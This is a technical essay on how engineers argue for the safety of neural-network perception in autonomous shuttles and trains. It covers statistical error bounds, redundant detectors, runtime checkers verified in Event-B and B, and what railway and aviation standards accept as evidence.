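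The shuttle's own behaviour also affects which images its camera takes. If the test images come from a human driver who always stops at least 12 metres from an obstacle, they include none from the distances where an error causes a collision. After a reading of 14 or less, the shuttle stays where it is and takes more readings, perhaps for hours while the light changes, and it moves as soon as one reading exceeds 14. The network therefore processes many different images during a long wait, and misreading one of them can be enough to make the shuttle move. Changing the guard changes where the shuttle stops, so the engineer would have to measure p again.

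### Confusion matrices

A more detailed approach records how often each true state leads to each estimate. The resulting table is a confusion matrix, and Păsăreanu and colleagues collected such figures for TaxiNet. For the shuttle, tests might give these counts:

| True distance | Reading at most 14 | Reading above 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres or less | 9,999 | 1 |
| 15 metres or more | 150 | 9,850 |

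The engineer can replace the camera and the network with a random choice that follows these frequencies. At 5 metres, *sense* returns a reading above 14 with probability 0.0001. The machine becomes a small Markov model, and a probabilistic model checker can calculate the collision rate without processing any images. This calculation takes harmless errors into account, which the np bound does not.

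In the usual version of this model, each reading is a new random draw that depends only on the current state. Suppose the shuttle stands 5 metres from an obstacle for 100 readings. The model gives a collision probability of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, about 1 per cent. But a stationary camera records almost the same image every time. If all 100 readings are the same, the shuttle collides only if it faces a scene that is misread, and the probability is 0.01 per cent, about a hundredth of the model's figure.

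Now suppose the engineer requires two successive readings above 14 before the shuttle may advance. For one pair of readings at 5 metres, the model multiplies the error probabilities to get 0.0001², or 10⁻⁸. If both readings come from the same image, the true figure is still 10⁻⁴, so this time the model's figure is ten thousand times too low. The np bound avoids this mistake because it adds probabilities rather than multiplying them.

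The matrix entries are also uncertain. One error in 10,000 independent images is compatible with a true error rate of almost five in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. If the tests had found no errors at short distances, the matrix would contain a zero and the model checker would report that a collision was impossible, although the true error rate could still be three in 10,000.

### Six detectors on a freight train

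Testing can't establish an error rate of 10⁻¹⁴ for one network, so designers combine several detectors, each with a much higher error rate. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses such a design for freight trains that run without staff at up to 120 kilometres per hour. It takes 10⁻⁷ per hour as the tolerable rate of reporting a clear track when an obstacle is present.

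The design has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing or a differently trained network. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does. If the three modules disagree, the train brakes. Unless the voting equipment is faulty, the system therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

Published results at the time suggested that no channel would miss fewer than 2 per cent of obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues assume 4 per cent, and two occasions every 24 hours on which an obstacle appears or the images are degraded:

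```
one channel fails                      0.04
both channels of one module fail       0.04²    =  0.0016
all three modules fail                 0.0016³  ≈  4.1 × 10⁻⁹
rate, with 2 occasions in 24 hours     (2/24) × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹  ≈  3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour
```

The resulting rate is about 300 times lower than the tolerable rate. A single module would have a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, far above the tolerable rate. Gleirscher and colleagues also included sensor and voting equipment faults in a Markov model and found that these faults hardly affected the result.

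Part of the improvement comes from counting two occasions a day instead of 36,000 readings an hour. Counting occasions makes sense for a train that brakes at the first detection, because extra readings give it more chances to detect the obstacle. For the shuttle, however, each extra reading at close range is another chance for a fatal error.

The design improves safety but causes unnecessary stops. If each of the six channels raised a false alarm on 2 per cent of clear images, independently of the others, at least one would do so on about 11 per cent of clear images.

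The 4 per cent figure itself needs evidence, and Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate how much. If a network misses a share p̂ of n independent test images, they take the upper limit for the true rate to be

p̂ + 1/(2n) + z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z is 3.09 for 99.9 per cent confidence. To keep this limit within 0.001 of a measured rate of 0.04 takes about 370,000 images. That is a practical number, unlike 10¹⁴, because the design tolerates such a high error rate in each channel.

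Peleska and colleagues regard the independence of the test images as the crucial problem, because the network may treat two obstacles in much the same way even if they look different to a person. They therefore propose a second method, which divides the images into classes. Any two images in a class are connected by a path through other images along which the network's answer doesn't change. Each batch of tests must include an image from every known class, and simulations then indicate how common an undiscovered class could be.

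The worked example uses invented figures because no public collection of real railway obstacle images was available. In this example, with 450,000 images, an undiscovered class could account for at most about one image in 100,000. The classes show which of the network's responses the tests have covered, but they can't show that the test collection contains every kind of obstacle the train will meet.

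### Do the detectors fail independently?

Multiplying the six channels' miss rates of 0.04 to get 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ is valid only if the channels fail independently. If they all missed the same obstacles, the system would overlook 4 per cent of them, or about one every 300 hours. The independence assumption therefore lowers the estimated miss rate by a factor of about ten million.

A small departure from independence is enough to exceed the tolerable rate. With two occasions a day, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows the whole system to fail on 1.2 occasions in a million. The design therefore misses its target if all six channels share a blind spot that covers more than one obstacle in about 830,000. The undiscovered class in the worked example, at one image in 100,000, would be negligible for a single network with a 4 per cent error rate, but a blind spot shared by all six channels that covered one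 obstacle in 100,000 would by itself produce about eight times the tolerable rate.

The channels can also be independent in any given conditions and still tend to fail together. Suppose each channel misses 1 per cent of obstacles by day and 31 per cent at night, and one obstacle in ten appears at night. The average is still 4 per cent:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.04.

But the probability that all six miss an obstacle is now about 0.1 × 0.31⁶, or 8.9 × 10⁻⁵. This gives 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which is 74 times the tolerable rate and over 20,000 times the rate from the simple multiplication.

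Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that bad weather can affect all the cameras at once. They expect at least one channel of a module to detect that its images are useless and trigger an emergency stop. That may work for dense fog, which leaves no visible shapes, but dusk or light rain can make obstacles harder to recognise while the images still look normal.

To detect the remaining dependence, they propose recording which pixels each channel relied on for each image and applying a chi-square test, a standard check for statistical dependence, to the two sets of records. If the test found dependence, engineers would retrain the network or change its structure.

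Passing this test would be fairly weak evidence. One channel could rely on an obstacle's outline and the other on its texture, and both could still miss a grey obstacle at dusk. A test on a few hundred thousand images would probably also fail to reveal a shared blind spot that affects one obstacle in 830,000. The test could also detect harmless dependence, because two channels that work well should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle. The railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, a restriction that Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge.

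Engineers could avoid the assumption by testing the six channels together. To show a joint failure rate below 1.2 in a million with 95 per cent confidence, they would need about 2.5 million independent occasions without a joint failure. That many tests would be expensive, but far more practical than 10¹⁴. The test conditions would still have to match those in service.

### Attackers choose their images

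The np bound gives no protection against an attacker who searches for images that the network misreads. If the network gives a reading of 15 when a certain small box is 10 metres away, an attacker can make a collision almost certain by putting that box in the street, however rarely the network fails on ordinary images. The derivation of np is still valid, but its premise is false for this shuttle, because the probability that the next reading breaks the contract is no longer at most p.

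The six channels of the freight train have the same weakness. An attacker can search for an object that all of them miss, and the product of their error rates on ordinary obstacles does not measure how hard that search would be. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend looking for adversarial examples before starting the statistical tests, but their reason is to avoid retraining the network and repeating the tests.

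Demonic nondeterminism is the right way to model an attacker, although it seemed too pessimistic for the Firewire devices. M3's proof holds whichever reading from 0 to d + 4 the attacker chooses. To use that proof against an attacker, the engineer has to show that the network's reading stays in this range for every image the attacker can produce, and measuring an error rate cannot show that.

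## Can a proved checker around the network make its specification unnecessary?

Engineers find it hard to show, by proof or measurement, that a network's readings stay within a bound. Some designs avoid needing one by letting the unproved component return anything and placing a small program, simple enough to prove correct, between it and the motors. This works well when the component only chooses what the vehicle should do. When it also reports what is in front of the vehicle, the program has to tell correct reports from wrong ones, and the image alone may not contain enough information for that.

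### Switching to a proved controller

The Simplex architecture runs two controllers side by side. The advanced controller may be a neural network or any other program that is hard to verify, while the baseline controller is simple and proved safe. A decision module can hand control to the baseline controller. According to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), the designer identifies the states from which the baseline controller can always keep the vehicle safe, and the module switches at the boundary of that region. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

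For the shuttle, suppose a trained planner sets a variable p to go or stay. Leaving out the phases, the two events become:

```
event advance   when  p = go  and  d > 10
                then  d := d − 10
event halt      when  p = stay  or  d ≤ 10
                then  nothing changes
```

The guard-strengthening obligation for *advance* is d ≥ 1, p = go, d > 10 ⊢ d > 10. This holds whatever value the planner chooses for p, so Simplex removes every obligation about the planner. The engineer doesn't have to specify the planner or measure its errors, and can retrain it without repeating a proof. The obligations for the decision module and the baseline controller remain.

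However, these guards use the true distance d. The real decision module has only the reading e, so its guard is e > 10 and the proof again needs an invariant that links e to d. Jackson and colleagues point out that in Simplex, the software that turns sensor data into controller inputs lies outside the safety controller, so the safety argument depends on that software being correct.

### A driving controller in three levels of refinement

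*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, by Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, applies Simplex to a car that must change lanes and stop at a set place on the roadside. They divide the manoeuvre into four stages and use the same three levels of refinement for each. In the last stage the car only has to stop in time. The first machine has the car's position x and speed v, and its main invariant is

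target − x ≥ v² / 2b,

where b is a comfortable rate of braking. As long as this holds, the car can stop before the target. The machine has one event for a control cycle, whose guard requires the invariant to hold afterwards, so invariant preservation is trivial.

The second machine introduces the two controllers and the decision module. The advanced controller may do anything the first machine's guard allows, which includes the car's physical limits. Guard strengthening now requires a proof that the decision module hands over early enough. The third machine specifies that the baseline controller cruises for a calculated time and then brakes.

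Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa found the switching condition while trying to prove that the second machine preserves an invariant. The advanced controller may act in the next cycle only if the car could still stop in time after two cycles of full acceleration. Suppose that a cycle lasts one second and that the car is travelling at 10 m/s, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s². It would travel 24 metres while accelerating and another 24.5 metres while braking, so the controller may act only if the car has at least 48.5 metres in which to stop.

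| Full acceleration for | Distance covered | Final speed | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 11 m | 12 m/s | 18 m | 29 m |
| 2 cycles | 24 m | 14 m/s | 24.5 m | 48.5 m |

At 40 metres from the target, the advanced controller can safely finish the current cycle. If it then kept control for another cycle, the car could end up 16 metres from the target and need 24.5 metres to stop. The baseline controller must therefore take over after the current cycle. A rule based on only one cycle would involve comparing 29 metres with 40, and would leave the advanced controller in charge.

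Earlier stages involve other cars, which the case studies assume travel at constant speed. The required gap to a car in front is the controlled car's comfortable braking distance minus the other car's emergency braking distance. If both travel at 20 metres per second and brake at 4 and 8 metres per second squared respectively, the gap is 50 − 25 = 25 metres.

Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa discharged every proof obligation by hand. Their machines use real numbers, which Event-B supports only through an extension, and Rodin's automatic provers are weak with that extension. They also left perception errors out of the case studies. To handle these errors, they suggest adding a separate variable for the target's perceived position and a safety margin based on how far that position can be from the true one. This would bring back a perception contract and the same need for evidence to support it.

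### A proof that disagreed with a simulator

In the 2025 case study of the ABZ conference on formal methods, a trained controller drives a car on a highway and chooses whether to brake, accelerate or do neither. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They proved that a car obeying certain conditions never collides with another car in its lane, however long the trip. The proof holds when the car's reaction time and braking power vary within limits.

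They used this proof to derive a formula that a program can evaluate before each action. A monitor version of the program replaces an unsafe action with a fallback such as braking. A shield version picks the action that the trained controller rates highest among those the formula permits. In 1,000 simulated runs in which the car in front braked hard, the trained controller crashed in 99.6 per cent without either version and in none with either one.

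The work also exposed several mismatches between the written specification and the simulator. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator settings used to train the supplied controllers, "brake" lowered the target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 got a new target of 15 and sped up. The simulator also braked at full power every time, although the specification allowed for weaker brakes.

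Prebet and colleagues changed the training and produced a controller that had no crashes in 1,000 tests with a braking car in front. A network verifier still found 11,059 input regions where the controller's action was unsafe. Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car in front braked. In 181 of the ordinary traffic crashes and 40 of the others, the car crashed even if it braked as hard as it could, which the proof had ruled out. These crashes occurred because the simulator calculated motion in coarse time steps, and they disappeared with finer ones.

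The theorem was true, but it assumes that the system fits the specification, and that assumption was false for the supplied controllers. Prebet and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the simulator because the specification supported their reading, but they note that in other projects the error could be in the proved description.

Their formula assumes that the cars' measured positions and speeds are correct. If a sensor placed the car in front 20 metres too far away, the formula could allow an acceleration that causes a crash. A monitor of this kind therefore protects against bad decisions but not against perception errors.

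### Evidence for a small checker

Jackson and colleagues proposed certified control to deal with perception errors. The main controller, which may contain neural networks, must submit a certificate as evidence for each proposed action. The certificate contains the action, selected sensor data and, where necessary, an interpretation such as a distance. A monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the check fails. The monitor can be small because checking an answer can be simpler than finding one. The sensors sign their data, so the controller can choose which measurements to include but cannot alter or invent any.

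They considered giving the monitor its own simple perception instead, but concluded that it would fail one of three requirements: being small enough to verify, intervening only when necessary, and catching real dangers. In snow, a simple monitor with a laser scanner either brakes for snowflakes or ignores some obstacles. A monitor that can tell snowflakes from obstacles is hard to verify.

In Event-B, the design changes what the engineer has to assume. Let obs relate each distance to the sensor data that can arise at that distance, as cam did for images. Let chk be the checker, a function of sensor data s and a proposed reading r.

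```
machine M5 refines M0
  gluing invariant   ph = act  ⇒  e ≤ d + 4
  event accept       any   s, r
                     when  ph = sense  and  (d,s) ∈ obs  and  chk(s,r) = TRUE
                     then  e := r,  ph := act
  event reject       any   s, r
                     when  ph = sense  and  (d,s) ∈ obs  and  chk(s,r) = FALSE
                     then  e := 0,  ph := act
  other events as in M3
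```

The network doesn't appear in this machine. Its output is the parameter r, which can be any whole number. A rejected reading becomes 0, so the shuttle halts. The proof needs only one fact about the checker, its soundness:

∀x,s,r · (x,s) ∈ obs ∧ chk(s,r) = TRUE ⇒ r ≤ x + 4.

Certified control thus requires chk to be sound instead of requiring a bound on the network's readings. This is progress, because chk can be a short program that people can read and verify. But the relation obs is still in the formula, and whether the axiom can be justified depends on how well someone can describe the connection between the sensor data and the world. Soundness also does not guarantee usefulness, since a checker that rejects everything is sound but never lets the shuttle move.

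### Laser points and lane lines

With a laser scanner, part of that connection is simple physics, because each measured point shows that the straight line from the scanner to that point was clear. Jackson and colleagues' certificate for driving ahead is a set of such points. The monitor checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away, that the points span the lane, and that no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set limit.

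Suppose the lane is 2 metres wide and the limit on horizontal gaps is 20 centimetres. An obstacle 30 centimetres wide would block at least one of the lines, and the scanner would record a point on the obstacle instead of behind it. If the controller misclassifies those points as snow and leaves them out, the certificate will have a gap of more than 20 centimetres and the monitor will reject the certificate. At worst, the controller's error causes an unnecessary stop.

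The monitor had 32 lines of code, against 2,162 for the controller functions and libraries that produced the certificate. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used the solver Z3 to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. They tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the way was clear. When they altered the controller to filter out plastic cables, used as fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate.

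The proved property covers only obstacles that exceed the permitted gaps in both width and height, so a tall, thin pole could go undetected. The property also depends on the scanner, which the engineer still has to trust. An engineer can state these limits in numbers or test them on a single device, much like the tolerance of a rangefinder.

Their second certificate is for lane lines in a camera image. The monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel, are the right distance apart, and match bright edges in the image. Jackson and colleagues consider this certificate inherently less trustworthy than the first, because a lane line is a social convention and a pixel has no fixed physical meaning. In one of their examples, from a Tesla, sunlight reflected along a concrete barrier looked like a lane line. Their checks rejected that image, but the researchers accept that another false line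 might pass.

They therefore added laser points to show whether each line lies on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on a raised platform, the camera image looked plausible, but the combined monitor rejected the certificate. However, the monitor took the position of the ground from the unproved controller. The software that estimates this position is too complex to verify easily, so the safety argument also has to assume that it is correct.

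### Railway signs and the cost of a rejection

KI-LOK, a German research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, combined a B specification, a shield and a checker for trains in a shunting yard. In *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) first assumed perfect perception. For reduced versions of the specification, they verified that a train never reaches a dangerous situation if it moves only after correctly detecting every signal, switch, obstacle and track. The full version had too many states to verify. They concluded that the correctness of obstacle detection has no mathematical description, and limited the formal analysis to the system around the detector.

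Some signs are easier to define. The stop sign Sh0 and two signs that permit movement, Sh1 and Wn7, all contain two half-circles and differ only in their angle. The checker in Roßbach and Leuschel's *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) looks for two outlines of similar size and angle in the part of the image where the detector reports a sign. The angle must be within 18 degrees of 0 for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 or 90 for Wn7.

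They tested it on 28,283 generated images. For one version of the detector, the checker reduced false detections from 3,545 to 3 and correct detections from 26,790 to 22,831. They had not yet verified the checker's code, but a proof would not have removed all the remaining errors. In one, the image met every condition in the definition but did not show the sign, so a correct implementation of the definition would accept it too.

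*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* reports the results of adding the checker and a shield to the simulation described earlier, in which the B specification takes the YOLOv8 detector's output as input. The shield, part of the B specification, used a map of the signals. It ignored any signal detected away from the mapped positions and stopped the train if the detector found no signal at one of them. The researchers ran each configuration 500 times. A run ended when a dangerous situation occurred or the train could go no further.

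| Protection | Safe runs | Distance | Correct detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 6.4 | none | 500 |
| checker | 63.2% | 221.2 | 2,335 | 0 |
| shield | 82.8% | 247.8 | 9,155 | 20,611 |
| shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 | 2,094 | 0 |
| shield, and checker except on stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 8,929 | 20,993 |

The unprotected train was safe in every run because it hardly moved. Early in each of the 500 runs, the detector reported one stop signal that did not exist, and the train stopped before reaching the first real one. As with the network that always reports 0, a safety score has to be read together with the distance travelled.

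Adding the checker to the shield made 99 more of the 500 runs dangerous. The checker removed all the false detections, but it also rejected many correct ones, and the system treated a rejected detection as if the detector had found nothing. The researchers traced some of the dangerous runs to signals that changed. The detector first correctly recognised a signal that permitted movement, which met the shield's requirement. The signal then changed to stop, but the checker wrongly rejected the new detection. The shield no longer intervened, so the train passed the stop signal.

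The shuttle would have the same fault if M5's *reject* kept the old reading instead of setting it to 0. Suppose the shuttle correctly reads 20, advances until the obstacle is 10 metres away, and the checker rejects the next reading. Then e is still 20, so the shuttle advances into the obstacle. Rodin would expose this fault, because *reject* would have to preserve e ≤ d + 4, and 20 is more than 10 + 4.

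A failed check is therefore safe only if it leads to a safe action. Discarding a report that permits movement is safe if the vehicle then stops, but discarding one that requires a stop removes a warning. When the researchers exempted stop signals from the check, the share of safe runs rose to 80.4 per cent. That was still 12 fewer safe runs than with the shield alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

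Even the best configuration that made progress was dangerous in about one run in six. A checker can examine only what the detector reports, so it can't catch a stop signal that the detector misses. The map helps when the detector misses a signal at a known place, but it can't show whether the signal currently means stop or go. Leuschel and colleagues doubt that the method will extend to other signs and objects, few of which have such a simple geometric definition.

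### A free track and its geometry

ClearSy's free-track detector follows certified control more closely, because the network must supply evidence before the train may move. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes a network that proposes a path along the track and a safety controller, developed with the B method, that checks it. According to *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025), the network looks for the track in one camera's image, and the controller then searches for rail edges along the proposed path in a second camera's image. The controller also checks that the rails are parallel and 1,435 millimetres apart, with plausible curves and slopes, and calculates how far the verified path extends.

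The small network was trained on 650 images from a train simulation game and reached about 90 per cent accuracy. The design doesn't depend on that accuracy, because if the network proposes a path where there are no rails, the controller should reject it and return a free distance of 0.

The main safety property is that the reported distance never exceeds the true free distance. Henon divides the argument for it into four parts:

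- a path that passes the check really is free track;
- the geometric formulas for its length are correct;
- the code implements those formulas;
- the hardware runs the code correctly.

Proof in B is suited to the code, and ordinary mathematics covers the formulas. The first part is a claim about the world, which Henon supports by arguing that only a free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart.

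That argument depends on what counts as a free path. Suppose a box one metre wide and half a metre high lies midway between the rails, and the camera is three metres above the middle of the track. The box hides a strip of ground at most 1.2 metres wide behind it, so both rails remain visible. The controller could accept the path even though the train would hit the box. Checking the space between the rails as well would require a description of what empty track looks like, including sleepers, gravel, snow and shadows.

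Henon presents the detector as a proof of concept and says that a real system would combine several kinds of sensor. Lecomte describes ongoing work that does not address full certification. Still, the detector shows that B can cover the safety-critical software without any proof about the network. One short statement about rails and obstacles remains unproved, and people who know railways can look for exceptions to it.

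### Checking answers against each other

A checker can also compare the network's answers with each other, without any information about the correct answer. In *Policing Functions for Machine Learning Systems*, Hoang, Sato and colleagues use relations that should hold between answers to related inputs. For example, sharpening a picture of a traffic sign should not change which sign the program recognises. Their policing function makes a sharpened copy of each image, runs the recognition program on both, and reports an error if the answers differ.

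The Event-B model of the function has two constants, p and s. The constant p contains the input-output pairs that the real program can produce, and s contains the correct pairs. The model does not have to define s completely, and an axiom states only that an image and its sharpened copy have the same correct answer. If the program gives different answers for the two images, at least one of the pairs must lie outside s. The refinement proof establishes this, but it cannot identify which answer is wrong.

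Suppose the shuttle's network returns 15 for an image and 10 for its sharpened copy. The policing function detects a problem, and the shuttle can halt. If the network returns 15 for both when the true distance is 10 metres, the function detects no problem. In Hoang and colleagues' machine, the event for normal operation likewise requires that the program can produce the answer, but not that the answer is correct. They describe the work as theoretical and had not yet evaluated it on standard image sets.

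### What the checker needs besides the image

The image q is again useful here, since it shows a large box at 15 metres in Northtown and a small one at 10 metres in Southtown. A checker that has only q and the proposed reading of 15 must give the same result in both towns. If it accepts the reading, Southtown's shuttle hits the box, and if it rejects the reading, Northtown's shuttle stops for no reason. The original gap remains, but it is smaller because the unproved premise is now about a short program instead of millions of weights. Closing the gap requires information that differs between the towns.

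A map can supply that information. If Northtown keeps a register of its boxes and their sizes, the checker can calculate how large each box should look at the proposed distance. The proof then depends on the register being complete and current. That assumption is reasonable for fixed objects that an authority controls, such as railway signals, but a map will not show a parcel that someone has just left in the lane.

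Physical constraints can do more. The obstacle in M0 does not move, and the shuttle advances ten metres at a time. With the simple camera geometry used earlier, a box that appears h₁ pixels high before an advance and h₂ pixels high after it is now at a distance of

10 · h₁ / (h₂ − h₁) metres.

In Southtown, the one-metre box appears 50 pixels high at 20 metres and 100 pixels high at 10 metres. The formula gives 10 metres, so the checker can reject a reading of 15 metres without knowing the size of the box. The checker needs two images, a measurement of how far the wheels have turned, and a way to find the same box in both images.

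The constraint must also be true. Suppose the box is on a trolley, starts 16 metres away, and rolls 4 metres further away while the shuttle advances 10 metres. The true distance is then 10 metres, but the formula gives almost 17, and the checker would let the shuttle drive into the box. A specification that includes moving obstacles would need a limit on their speed and a larger margin.

An independent sensor closes the gap when it measures the quantity that matters for safety through a physical law with known tolerances. A laser rangefinder pointed along the lane would distinguish the two towns. If the shuttle needs only that distance, it could use the laser reading directly and would not need the network. Combining the two is more useful when the network does something difficult, such as separating snow from obstacles, and the sensor data can confirm the result.

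A second camera with another network is weaker support because the two networks may fail on the same obstacles, as the freight train's six channels may.

None of these additions helps much when safety depends on what an object is. Jackson and colleagues note that a paper bag and a falling rock can produce the same gap in a laser certificate, so their monitor has to treat both as obstacles. This is safe if the vehicle can stop safely, but it means the vehicle stops for bags. Letting it drive over bags would require a check that distinguishes them from rocks, and that check would need a definition of how each can appear to the sensors.

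## What do safety standards accept as evidence for such a system?

Before the shuttle carries passengers, an authority has to decide whether the proofs, tests and checks are enough evidence. Railway authorities have made such decisions about B since the 1990s, and they accept a proof as evidence for a limited part of a system. They have no comparable practice for trained networks.

### What a B proof can replace

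European railway standards give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 and list development techniques for each level. EN 50128, for many years the standard for railway software, highly recommends formal methods at SIL 3 and SIL 4, according to Bonvoisin's *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2017). Bonvoisin, who worked for the Paris transport operator RATP, lists as a drawback that the methods cover only application software or the verification of hardware.

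In practice, the credit means fewer tests. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers used proofs instead of any unit tests, which check pieces of code one at a time, for the safety-critical software of Paris's line 14 and the Roissy airport shuttle. People proved 8.1 per cent of line 14's 27,800 proof obligations by hand, and 3.3 per cent of the shuttle's 43,610. Certified generators then produced the Ada code from B, so nobody could introduce an error by retyping it. The engineers still ran integration tests and tests of the whole system.

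Event-B proofs about whole systems offer a different benefit by giving an authority a list of premises that need evidence from elsewhere. For a controller that keeps Alstom's metro trains apart, a B proof showed that the software met its specification, but not that its algorithm prevented collisions. Engineers used Event-B to link the trains' actual positions to the protected zones that the software calculated. On New York's Flushing line, Event-B modelling revealed assumptions about other subsystems, which the engineers passed on to the people concerned.

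### A platform-door controller that won approval

COPPILOT controls the screen doors on metro platforms. It has no connection to the trains, so it uses platform sensors to detect whether a train has stopped and opened its doors. In *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre (2007) describe how ClearSy developed it for RATP.

RATP first had in mind two laser rangefinders and two independent image-recognition programs. The team considered it too risky to design two such programs, independent but in agreement, in so short a project. It chose microwave, infrared and laser sensors instead and had the controller recognise a train from the order in which they respond. The evidence then came from several places:

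| What ClearSy had to show | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The design is safe when the sensors work normally | B proof with about 1,000 obligations |
| The program matches the design | tests, because no qualified translator had generated the code |
| Sensor disturbances rarely cause a dangerous error | a separate safety case with a mathematical model |
| The assumed frequencies of disturbances are right | an eight-month trial on three platforms |

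A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. A separate team wrote this safety case, with a mathematical model independent of the B model.

The controller handled about 96,000 trains during the trial without a fault. That alone could not have shown that it met SIL 3, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Three controllers running for eight months accumulate at most about 17,500 hours, which is only enough to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. But disturbances are much more common than dangerous failures, so the trial could check how often disturbances occur, and the mathematical model could then be used to calculate the dangerous failure rate from those frequencies.

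The French authorities approved the system. ClearSy (2024) reports that later versions, suitable for functions up to SIL 4, operate on several metro lines in São Paulo.

COPPILOT's safety argument has the structure the shuttle needs, with a proof that assumes good sensor data and separate evidence about bad data. It was easier to complete than the shuttle's would be, because the team could list the disturbances and estimate how often each occurs, while nobody can draw up a similar list of the scenes a network will misread.

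### Why ordinary software standards do not fit

Railway software standards require engineers to break system requirements down into software requirements, then into components and code. In the shuttle's controller, the requirement to advance only at readings above 14 becomes a single comparison in the code. A reviewer can read that line, and a tester can run it with readings of 14 and 15.

The requirement that the network return at most 14 for an obstacle within 10 metres cannot be traced to a particular line of code, because whether the network meets it depends on all the weights together. Test coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, is also no longer meaningful, because processing a single image can execute almost every line of the program that evaluates the network.

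*Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* (Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, 2024) gives the view of the French railway safety authority, EPSF. A conventional program produces the expected result if its rules are complete and are coded and executed correctly. With a trained network, a computer can carry out every calculation correctly and still get the wrong answer, because the result also depends on values set during training.

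*Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey, finds that railways have no standard route for certifying such networks. It attributes this partly to their "non-deterministic behavior". The shuttle's network is deterministic because its weights are fixed, so the same image always gives the same reading, but there is no specification to check that reading against.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical obstacle detection, because accuracies of 80 to 99 per cent fall short of what the SILs require. The comparison is loose, since accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, while a SIL limits failures per hour. Gleirscher and colleagues, who combined six fairly inaccurate detectors, think authorities could already certify freight trains that use such a combination.

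### What the newer documents require

EN 50716 (CENELEC, *Railway Applications*, 2023), the successor to EN 50128, still relies on traceable requirements and on verification at each stage of development. It also warns that there is no known way to show that reasonably complex safety-related software is free of faults, especially "specification and design faults". This warning applies to proofs.

A draft amendment to CENELEC's *Railway Applications* adds guidance on machine learning but no new requirements. It describes four problems that engineers can't yet be confident of solving:

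- obtaining training data that are complete and accurate enough;
- verifying the trained software;
- confirming that it has learned the right function;
- dealing with adversarial attacks and the lack of causal reasoning.

The draft is too pessimistic about verification. It treats the structure of trained software as impossible to analyse, but network verifiers have proved bounds for networks with over a hundred million parameters. The difficulty with these verifiers is the one the draft lists first, which is knowing whether the engineers' images represent those the camera will take.

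In its white paper *AI in Railway Software*, the vendor Critical Software interprets a table in EN 50716 as prohibiting machine learning in the software architecture at any SIL. The draft amendment seems less absolute, because it discusses using machine learning for functions with a SIL. Developers would have to write the network's program and the training program to the usual standard, and the complete software would have to reach the integrity level of its function. The draft does not explain how to show that the trained weights meet that level.

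Boucault and colleagues are more specific about what an authority would want. Developers would have to:

- demonstrate a level of accuracy for a stated area of use, including light, weather and speed;
- monitor whether the accuracy lasts as sensors age and surroundings change;
- reproduce what the network did after an accident;
- ensure that people have the skills and tools to question its output.

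They expect the evidence on accuracy to be partly statistical, because a formal demonstration seems out of reach for now.

EPSF authorises only complete vehicles or fixed installations, so it will not approve a neural network separately. Boucault and colleagues explain why using the example of a detector that distinguishes people, animals, trees, rocks and smoke. The train brakes for everything except smoke, which makes it speed up to escape a fire. Mistaking a rock for a tree is harmless, but mistaking it for smoke makes the train accelerate into the rock. Which errors matter therefore depends on how the rest of the train uses the detector's output.

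In aviation, the main document is ED-324 (SAE's ARP6983), which covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft. Supporting information and use cases are due in 2027.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, has developed its guidance partly through joint projects with the company Daedalean. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a development process that adds steps for data and training to the usual sequence of requirements, design and tests. Engineers check the trained network first on the development computers and again after converting it for the aircraft's hardware. They also verify independently that they used the right data. For the shuttle,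 the check after conversion would help show that the function f in the safety argument is the one that runs in the vehicle.

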